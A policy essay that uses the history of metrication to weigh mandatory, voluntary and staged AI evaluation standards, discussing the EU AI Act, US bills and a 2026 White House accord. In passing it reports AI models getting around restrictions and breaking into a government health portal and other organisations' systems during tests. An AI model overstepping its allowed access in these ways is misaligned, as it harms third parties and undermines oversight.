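# Voluntary, Mandatory and Staged Adoption of Common Measures: What Metrication Suggests for AI Evaluation Standards

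## What it means to adopt a common measure

Metrication is a country's switch from older units of measurement to metric ones in trade, industry, schooling and public life. It began in France in the 1790s, and by 2011 about 95% of the world's population lived in countries where the metric system was the only legal one. Some governments set a date by decree, others left the pace to businesses and their customers, and a few stopped partway and still use two sets of units.

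A similar choice has now come up over artificial intelligence. Companies that build AI models run evaluations on them, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do under stated conditions. Developers mostly choose these tests and the form in which they publish the results, and the choice is whether the law should prescribe either. Metrication offers two centuries of experience with common measures, but one large difference is that an AI capability, unlike a metre, has no single agreed physical reference. People who adopt a common measure agree to several things at once, and how much of the experience with metrication applies to AI depends on what those things are.

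### Unit, reference, procedure and reporting rule

A unit is an agreed amount of something with which people compare other amounts of the same kind. The formal definition in *Quantities and units*, a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires this comparison to give a ratio. For example, a 20-kilogram sack has 20 times the mass of the unit, one kilogram.

The reference is whatever fixes the size of the unit. Until 20 May 2019, the reference for the kilogram was the International Prototype Kilogram, a metal object made of 90% platinum and 10% iridium. *Kilogram*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the prototype's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, even if the object changed. Over a century, most of its official copies gained mass relative to it, by around 50 micrograms on average, and nobody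 could tell how much of the difference came from the copies getting heavier or the prototype getting lighter.

The present reference is a constant of nature. According to BIPM's *SI unit* page on the kilogram (BIPM is the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris), the definition fixes the Planck constant, *h*, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹. The metre and the second have definitions of their own, which leaves the kilogram as the only open term:

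1 kg = (*h* / 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴) m⁻² s

Laboratories cannot weigh an object directly against a constant, so they also need a procedure. The JCGM, an international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines a measurement procedure as a detailed description of a measurement, including any calculation, and adds that it usually contains enough detail for an operator to perform the measurement. For the kilogram, one procedure uses a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, and another uses the density of a near-perfect crystal. The laboratories' results still differ by more than metrologists would like. BIPM's *Dissemination of the kilogram from the second Consensus Value* (2023) reports that the responsible committee decided in 2017 to have countries work from a jointly agreed value until the spread between laboratories narrows enough. Even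 the kilogram therefore needs some negotiation, but all the laboratories are trying to measure the same thing, and when two of them disagree, at least one has an error to look for.

A car's fuel economy depends on speed, weather, traffic and whether the air conditioning is on, so clear definitions of the mile and the gallon are not enough to determine it. US federal law therefore specifies the test. According to *How Vehicles Are Tested*, a page on the government's fuel economy website, the car's drive wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a prescribed speed for every second of the run, and engineers calculate the fuel burned from the carbon in the exhaust. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists five such runs. Two represent city and highway driving, a third is faster and more aggressive, and the last two take place at 95°F with the air conditioning on and at 20°F with the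 heater and defroster on. The official figure is a weighted combination of all five.

In 2006 the EPA revised this procedure, starting with 2008 models, and also restated the ratings of cars already on sale. The Toyota Prius hybrid's rating fell from 60 to 48 miles per gallon in the city and from 55 to 46 overall, according to Automotive Fleet's *EPA Adjusts Miles-Per-Gallon Estimates for Hybrids* (2007). A Toyota spokesman said that the cars' actual mileage hadn't changed, only the numbers on the sticker (Healey, *Hybrid mpg estimates now reflect 'real world'*, 2007).

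The EPA's revision of its fuel economy ratings was more than a change of unit. WardsAuto's *New EPA Ratings Hit Fuel Sippers Hardest* gives the old Prius rating as both 55 miles per gallon and 4.2 litres per 100 kilometres, and either figure can be calculated from the other. No single factor converts the old ratings to the new ones, because the size of the change varied by model. By Automotive Fleet's figures, the city rating fell by 20% for the Prius and about 7% for the Hummer H3, a large off-road vehicle, so the EPA had to restate the figures model by model.

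A method-defined quantity exists only as the result of a specified test procedure. Rockwell hardness is the standard example. A machine presses a hard point into a piece of metal with a set load, and the depth of the dent gives the number. ISO classes Rockwell hardness as an ordinal quantity, which puts things in order but has no unit, and whose differences and ratios have no physical meaning. Steel that scores 60 is harder than steel that scores 30, but not twice as hard. Official fuel economy is also close to being a method-defined quantity.

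The remaining element, the reporting rule, determines what the tester must disclose, to whom and in what form. EPA's *Model Year 2008-2012 Fuel Economy Label* describes a window sticker with city and highway estimates for every new car and light truck. Reporting can fail even when the measurement is sound. NASA lost its $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because, as NIST's *U.S. Metrication FAQs* recounts, a contractor's software file did not give force in newtons, the unit NASA had specified.

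### What metrication involves

Metrication changes units but leaves most procedures alone. A grocer weighs potatoes the same way before and after. The change still takes considerable work, because units appear in so many places.

Adopting a common measure most obviously means changing trade law. Under the rules in *Weights and measures*, the British government's guide for traders, businesses in England, Scotland and Wales must use metric units for packaged and loose goods, except for draught beer and cider, milk in returnable containers and precious metals. Shops may add an imperial figure if it is no more prominent than the metric one. Traders then need scales, pumps and rulers that match the law. Revolutionary Paris needed 500,000 metre sticks but had only 25,000 in store a month after the metre became the sole legal unit. Manufacturers also have to reprint packaging and may want to change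 pack sizes.

The public cost of converting road signs to metric is hard to estimate. In *Metric Sign Conversion* (1995), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, multiplied Alabama's average of about $70 a sign by some 6 million signs on state and local roads and got $420 million. It called the result "very soft" because the number of signs was a guess.

Schooling and habit take longest to change. Guyana adopted the metric system in 2002 but made it mandatory in local trade only in 2017, after its schools had fully changed over. Australia's Metric Conversion Board, which ran the country's conversion in the 1970s, thought that paid advertising to teach the public would be largely wasted, and that people would learn metric units by encountering them. The UK Metric Association's *Australian experience*, an extract from the board's final report, describes how the board arranged this. Committees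 from each sector planned that sector's conversion, standards bodies rewrote technical standards in advance, and a target day, or "M-day", set when the change would happen. On 1 September 1972 the weather service began giving temperatures only in degrees Celsius, because it had concluded from experience abroad that people adapt more slowly when they see both scales.

### Three routes, and three meanings of "adopted"

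NIST distinguishes two main approaches. Under a decree, the government sets a cut-off date, after which the old unit is no longer lawful for a stated use. Organisations pay early and then have only one system to work with. Under voluntary uptake, the law permits the new unit and each firm decides when, or whether, to change. Firms absorb the cost as part of ordinary business, but the change can take a long time, and meanwhile they risk errors from handling two systems.

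A third route is a dual system, in which two sets of units are both in official or everyday use. Governments sometimes choose this and sometimes end up with it when one of the other two routes stalls. For lengths and weights, the two systems are less separate than they sound, because NIST defines American customary units in terms of metric ones. An inch is exactly 2.54 centimetres, so Americans and Germans use the same reference for length even though their units and numbers differ.

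Which countries count as metric depends on the test. A country might count because its law permits metric units, because its law requires them, or because people actually use them. The word "legal" can mean either of the first two, and NIST's definition of legal units covers those that the law has "required or permitted". Congress made metric units lawful in the United States in 1866 (ibiblio's *The Metric System in the United States* reproduces the Act) but has never made them compulsory for trade in general. Actual use varies by industry. NIST names Caterpillar and General Motors among companies that have been metric for years because they export and buy parts abroad, while small firms that sell locally still rely on customary units.

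The familiar map that shows the United States, Liberia and Myanmar as the only non-metric countries classifies countries solely by whether metric use is compulsory. NIST objects that the United States has been metric since 1866, but this relies just as heavily on whether metric use is legal. A visitor could not tell from either test which units to expect at a petrol station.

A measure can meet one of these tests and fail another for decades. Metric units were technically legal in Australia from 1947, according to Standards Australia's *Metric Kate*, yet the conversion board found only isolated metric usage there in 1970, the year Parliament passed a conversion Act. Conversely, French shoppers kept using the *livre*, for half a kilogram, long after the law had abolished it. People can also be wrong about what the law requires. GAO's *Getting a Better Understanding of the Metric System* (1978)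 found that many Americans, especially small businesses, believed conversion was mandatory, although a 1975 law had made it voluntary.

### What an AI evaluation produces

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI model 100 small pieces of software, each with a fault to repair, and an automatic check decides whether each repair works. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like this one, is called a benchmark, and is used mainly to compare models. If the model repairs 62 of the 100, the evaluation produces a log of what the model did, a pass or fail for each task, and a summary score of 62%.

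That figure depends on both the model and the test conditions. If the evaluator allows three attempts at each task and counts the best, the same model might score 75%. Different instructions, more computing time or access to a search engine could also change the score. Similarly, the Prius's rating changed without any change to the car.

Chance also affects a score of 62% on 100 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of tasks of this kind, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 9.5 percentage points either way. A rival model that scores 68% may be no better, although comparing the two task by task could reduce the uncertainty. Keller, Steed and Bergman note in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that some presentations of benchmark results omit error margins.

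They also raise a harder problem, construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Claims about mathematical reasoning, for example, often rest entirely on a score on mathematics problems. In the invented example, the 62% score describes only how the model did on 100 small repairs. It does not show that the model could do 62% of a programmer's job, or that it is twice as capable as a model that scores 31%. Keller and colleagues say that many current evaluations do not state precisely what they have measured. Whether anything in AI could serve as a proper unit is a separate, contested question.

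### What a rule could make common

An evaluation standard is an agreed document on how to run, score or report an evaluation. A government that wanted to put one into law or encourage its use could aim at four different things, all of which the American fuel economy regime already has.

| What the rule makes common | US fuel economy | The 100-task example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Carmakers must submit data for all their models each year | Developers must run a programming evaluation before release |
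| Procedure | Five driving cycles and a formula for combining them | The tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring |
| Reporting format | City and highway figures on the window sticker | The score with its margin of error, the attempts and the tools, in a set layout |
| Unit or threshold | Miles per gallon, and the level at which a tax on thirsty cars begins | Share of tasks completed, and a score above which extra safeguards apply |

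A requirement to test does not determine who does the testing. American carmakers test their own vehicles, and *How Vehicles Are Tested* reports that EPA confirms 15% to 20% of the results in its own laboratory.

A government can make one of the four compulsory and leave another to choice, but some combinations work badly. If developers had to test their models but had no common procedure, they would all produce results that could not be soundly compared. A threshold depends even more on the procedure. If the law set it at 70%, the model in the example would fall below the line with one attempt per task and above it with three. A common reporting format requires less agreement, since developers could keep their own tests and disclose the same details about them, but Keller and colleagues still list best practice in reporting among the open questions.

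Metrication mostly changed the last row of the table, in countries that had long since settled how to weigh and measure. In AI the other rows are still in dispute, and people draw four different conclusions from this. Some want governments to require common tests and reports from a fixed date, because developers will otherwise keep publishing figures that nobody can compare. Others would let developers, customers and standards bodies converge on measures through use, because a measure written into law too early may be the wrong one and hard to remove. A third group wants several measures to stay in official use, each covering what the others miss. A fourth thinks that AI is not ready for a common unit, and that for now governments should ask developers only to disclose what they tested and how.

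## The case for a mandatory standard with a fixed date

People who want governments to require common AI tests from a set date make two main arguments. One is that developers may all wait for each other to adopt a common measure, even if they would all gain from it. The other is that developers should not choose the tests by which the public judges them.

### Why everyone may wait

A common measure is worth little to whoever adopts it first. A shop that prices cheese by the kilogram while its neighbours use pounds has to buy new scales and deal with confused customers, and it gets most of the benefit only once the neighbours switch too. Each shopkeeper therefore has a reason to let the others go first. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner named this problem "excess inertia" in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), which models firms deciding whether to leave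 an old standard for a better one.

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each test their models in their own way. Switching to a common test would cost each of them $3 million. If both switch, customers can compare the models and trust the results more, which brings each developer $5 million in extra business, or $2 million after the cost of switching. A developer that switches alone pays the $3 million and gains no extra business. The table gives each developer's net gain in millions of dollars.

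| | B adopts the common test | B keeps its own test |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the common test** | A +2, B +2 | A −3, B 0 |
| **A keeps its own test** | A 0, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, because neither developer gains by switching alone when both have adopted the common test or both have kept their own. If A thinks B will adopt with probability *p*, then adopting is worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3, on average, in millions of dollars. A therefore expects to gain from adopting only if *p* is above 60%. If each developer thinks the other has a 50% chance of adopting, both keep their own tests and each forgoes the $2 million it would gain if both adopted.

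A could try to break the deadlock by going first. B would then gain $2 million by following and nothing by staying, so B would follow. Farrell and Saloner proved that firms do not get stuck if all of them prefer the new standard and all of them know it, so excess inertia requires some uncertainty. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B's costs are $6 million instead of $3 million, in which case B would lose money by following. Going first then gives A an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $3 million, an average loss of $500,000. A therefore waits, B waits for the same reason, and neither uses the common test, although both have low costs and would gain from it.

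Now suppose a law fines any developer $4 million if it has not adopted the common test by a certain date. Keeping the old test costs A $4 million whatever B does. Adopting the new one gains A $2 million at best and costs it $3 million at worst, so A should adopt without having to guess what B will do. The same is true of B, so both adopt, each gains $2 million, and neither pays the fine.

The date has to be enforceable for this to work. If developers think the government would collect the $4 million only one time in four, the expected fine is $1 million. Adopting is then worthwhile for A if it thinks B is more than 40% likely to adopt, down from 60%. That is enough to persuade two developers who each think the other is 50% likely to adopt, but a developer who puts the chance below 40% would still not adopt.

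The argument has two limits. First, a fine can make developers adopt a bad standard as easily as a good one. In the example, if the common test brought each developer only $2 million in business, both would lose $1 million by adopting it, but the $4 million fine would make them adopt it anyway. Second, AI has few developers to coordinate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, and five companies can talk to each other in a way that a country's shopkeepers cannot. Farrell and Saloner found that talking removes the deadlock when both firms want to switch, but makes a worthwhile switch less likely when they disagree about it. Developers may well disagree, because a company whose model would come last in a fair comparison has good reason to prefer no comparison.

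### Who should choose the test

The second argument rests on that conflict of interest. Five individuals and 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate on 16 September 2026 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits of AI models mandatory. The signatories said that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow.

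A voluntary scheme also leaves out anyone who chooses not to join. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that legislation is needed to require them at every company.

The letter mentions incidents and whistleblowers but does not describe them. An Australian case supports part of what it says. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its restrictions and broke into a section of a government health statistics portal that held private files. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI did not alert the government until September, and then wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day. This is good evidence for compulsory incident reporting but weaker evidence for a compulsory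 test, since it does not show whether a government-written test would have caught the problem beforehand.

A mandatory standard can set the test and still let developers run it, as American carmakers run the EPA's procedure on their own cars. The letter's signatories want more than this, and who runs the tests has been a main point of dispute in Congress. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described it as the fight in that month's Senate negotiations. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee suggested dividing the work by subject. Tests of whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while outside companies could test whether AI agents deceive their operators.

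The two arguments for a mandate conflict over state law. For coordination, one national test is better than a federal test plus a different one in each state, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, wants a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". But stricter state laws are welcome if the aim is to keep developers from setting their own rules, and the coalition asks Congress in its letter to preserve them. A federal law could partly satisfy both aims by setting a common test and letting states add safeguards that do not depend on new tests.

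### What is compulsory, from when, and with what penalty

The European Union already has a mandate in force. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations falls into this class. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

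These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model either itself or through appointed experts, restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, and fine the provider. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

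The EU set its dates before it settled the details of testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where its AI Office proposed scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk they test for, and the provider should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. The AI Office published this report eleven weeks after enforcement began, and described its views as open to change as the field develops.

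Australia's plan is at a much earlier stage. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator, mandatory reporting of AI security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models. The Straits Times reported no start date or penalty. Australia set target dates for each sector in its metric changeover, and the AI plan will need similar dates before companies can act on it.

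No federal mandate has passed in the United States. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and allowed the government to block unsafe models, but the talks had stalled by 29 September 2026 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By early December there were three other serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

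The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. In their press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also promise incident reporting and civil penalties.

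Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave testing to independent verification organisations instead of the government.

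Two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put developers that spend more on AI into higher tiers of coverage, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

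| | What is compulsory | From when | Penalty or sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing and incident reporting, with the procedure described only in general terms | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal |
| Australia's plan | Independent testing and breach reporting | None reported | None reported |
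| SAFE AI Act | Government testing, incident reporting and a safety threshold for models | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Civil penalties, liability and blocked releases |
| MONITOR Act | Outside testing, and approval before release | Only after Congress passes it | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside testing, with no binding safety threshold | Only after Congress passes it | Blocked releases |

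Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the biggest problem with SAFE. Even if the bill became law on 1 January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until July 2028. Companies and the regulator need time to prepare, and the regulator would have to write standards that do not exist yet. But developers will have released many new models by then, and the tests may need to differ from those the bill's drafters have in mind today.

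### The risk of making a bad test compulsory

The main objection to a mandate is that it could write a bad test into law. Unlike the length of a metre, which is correct by definition whatever people use it to measure, an AI test can be wrong from the start or become useless once models improve. Companies would still have to spend money on it, and customers and officials might trust the result more because the law required the test.

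Even some supporters of mandatory testing accept much of this. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the Obernolte–Trahan bill, concedes that "the tests don't exist yet" and that experts cannot say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which also backs the bill, warned against trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place".

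Their answer is to separate the duty to test from the choice of method. A law can require developers to test their models from a certain date, name the body that decides how, and let that body change the method without new legislation. The EU's phrase about the state of the art works this way. The framework that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published in October 2026 does too. Roll Call reports that it would have NIST set standards for frontier models and update them as the risks change, with continuous testing by government and third parties. American fuel economy rules show that this can work, because carmakers still had to test and label their cars when the EPA changed its test procedure in 2006.

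This is a good reply to the objection, but it makes the coordination argument harder to use. In the two-developer example, the $5 million gain came from both using the same test. A law that only requires developers to test their models by a fixed date could leave A and B with different tests, both lawful, and neither would get the $5 million. Freedman favours a competitive market of verifiers, which could have the same effect if each verifier uses its own methods. And if developers can choose among verifiers, they may pick the one with the easiest test, which the coalition letter is meant to prevent.

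To get the benefits of both arguments, a regulator would have to name one version of the test at a time, say when it takes effect, and replace it when it stops being useful. That is a lot of work when developers release new models every few months. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this problem with OpenAI's proposed federal plan, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess frontier models. It argued that the requirement would have real force only if the agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Scores on each new version of the test would also not be directly comparable with earlier scores, as happened with the Prius's mileage ratings, so the regulator would have to retest some older models to show whether newer ones had improved.

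## The case for voluntary adoption

Supporters of voluntary adoption would let developers and their customers, rather than a regulator, choose tests and replace them when they stop being useful, since developers and customers run the tests and use the results.

American and British officials made a similar case for letting industry decide when to go metric. Douglas Jay, the British trade minister, told Parliament in 1965 that the government wanted the change to go ahead sector by sector, after industry had asked for it. In 1971 the US Metric Study, a government inquiry, recommended that conversion costs "lie where they fall", so that each firm would pay its own and have a reason to keep them low. Congress made voluntary conversion national policy in the Metric Conversion Act of 1975. Both positions rest on the idea that firms know their own costs and customers better than a government does.

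### Who converts first, and who pays

A manufacturer that sells to metric countries gains from going metric even if local shops never do. Suppose that converting would cost the manufacturer $2 million and bring in $5 million, while a chain of local shops would pay the same $2 million and gain only $500,000. If a decree makes both convert, their net gain is $1.5 million. If the choice is voluntary, only the manufacturer converts and the gain is $3 million, and the government doesn't need to know any of these figures to get that result. The shops can switch later, when their scales wear out and metric ones cost no more than any others.

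A developer that sells to banks and hospitals has a lot to gain from test results its customers trust, so it has good reason to adopt a common test early and pay for it. A company whose model captions holiday photographs has less to gain and could wait.

The manufacturer's gain doesn't depend on the shops, so that example leaves out the problem of everyone waiting for everyone else. A voluntary agreement can help with that problem too. In the earlier example of two developers, A gains from adopting the common test once it thinks B is more than 60% likely to do the same. A public agreement could raise A's estimate above 60% without any fine, and a handful of companies can sign one quickly. This works only for companies that want a common test as long as the others use it, because a company that would rather not be compared has reason to sign and then do as little as possible.

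### Learning what works before fixing it

Developers are still learning how to run some tests safely. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had connected them to the internet by mistake, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Anthropic later reported a fourth case, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own. A test procedure written into law a year earlier might not have covered this danger, while developers can correct their own procedures at once. However, the affected organisations had not agreed to take part in the tests.

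Compulsion can also produce compliance only on paper, as when French shoppers kept using the *livre* after its abolition. This risk matters more for AI because the developer holds most of the information an evaluator needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies in a voluntary scheme may face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. A company has reason to answer such questions fully if it wants help finding weaknesses, but narrowly if it only wants a permit. This argument is reasonable for companies that want to know what an evaluation would find, but it barely addresses those that expect bad news.

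The last argument is that a government should not impose tests it cannot yet judge. In July the Congressional Research Service found it unclear who in the US government would do the technical work of building an AI benchmark, and with what resources. A voluntary government test needs the same expertise as a compulsory one, but developers can stop using a bad one without waiting for Congress.

### The June order and the August framework

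The present US approach began with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it.

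The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model meets the threshold and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The 30 days are a maximum, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains, and a developer does not have to wait for the government to finish testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

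The order's benchmark is classified, which fits poorly with the case for voluntary adoption. Customers cannot compare models on classified results, and other developers cannot copy a procedure they are not allowed to read, so the benchmark cannot spread through use as metric units can. Secrecy may be justified, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the process and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

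The agencies had until 1 August to produce the framework. On 3 August SiliconANGLE reported that White House cybersecurity officials had settled on an outline and would show a draft to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The White House had not yet published how companies would submit models, how the government would test them, or what would follow from the results.

The administration had just imposed restrictions on two of the companies with which it was discussing a voluntary scheme. In June it put export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, because it feared that foreign adversaries might use the model to attack American companies and infrastructure. It also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

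### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more than cybersecurity. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
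- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duties now, but allows for these measures to become law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

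*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated the draft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. For supporters of voluntary adoption, this is how it should work, because the people who understand the technology agreed on something their competitors would sign. But a company subject to the rules wrote the first version of them, which is an example of what the coalition of advocacy groups complained about in its September letter to the Senate.

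Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Neither company has even a moral obligation to follow it, and it set no timetable for the signatories.

### The dates agreed on 3 December

The timetable came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in early October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published the dates that evening. The commitments below are from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

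| Deadline | What each company committed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and by what standard it judges |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Exactly which risks the controls must cover |
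| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the six companies' standards will match |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | What happens if the committee does not meet, or finds a failure |

The wording of the commitments varies in strength. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. The controls must monitor models around "critical areas", which the government and companies have not fully defined, according to IT之家's report on the meeting, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

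The order of the dates is also a problem, because each company must hire its auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due. Unless the auditors bring their own criteria, they will have to wait for each company to write its standards and then check the company against them. All six audits could be favourable without showing which company has the safest models. Of the four things that a rule could make common, the accord so far provides only a duty to check, which is voluntary. The companies' regular meetings could still produce a common procedure, reporting format and threshold.

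### A testing centre closer to the White House

Voluntary testing depends on developers trusting whoever receives their models. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of the Commerce Department that assesses new models. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

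In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By 8 November staff at the centre were reporting informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

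A closer link to the White House could help the centre get other agencies' attention, and a White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems. But the White House also negotiates with AI companies and has political relationships with them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), by contrast, calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

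None of this shows that the centre has favoured or punished anyone. But a developer that fears political treatment can stay out of a voluntary scheme, and customers may discount a good result if they suspect favouritism. The end of publication may do more damage, because customers cannot reward a developer for results they do not see.

### Why a company might keep its pledge

The obvious objection is that companies will abandon a pledge that carries no penalty as soon as it becomes expensive. For example, a company might ignore a fault that an auditor finds the week before a launch if a rival is about to release a better model. Some evidence supports this worry. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

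Supporters reply that breaking a pledge can damage a company's reputation and cost it business, even if no law penalizes the breach. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, so a company caught breaking a safety promise could expect little sympathy. Tech Times suggests that companies that cooperate with federal testing could gain credibility with government agencies, banks, hospitals and operators of essential systems. A government could go further and buy only from companies that complete the audits, which would make the pledge nearly compulsory for anyone who wants its contracts.

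Suppose a company has pledged to undergo an audit. Skipping it would save $10 million, but the company would lose $40 million in contracts if customers found out. On average, keeping the pledge saves money if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If discovery would also add 20 percentage points to the chance of a law that would cost the company $100 million, the expected loss from discovery rises by $20 million, and the threshold falls to about 17%.

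The threat of law gives the companies a reason to watch one another, since one company's breach could bring regulation on all six. The threat need not involve a particular law. The bills in Congress all involve some outside or government testing, and California's SB 813 deals with independent verification at state level. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start".

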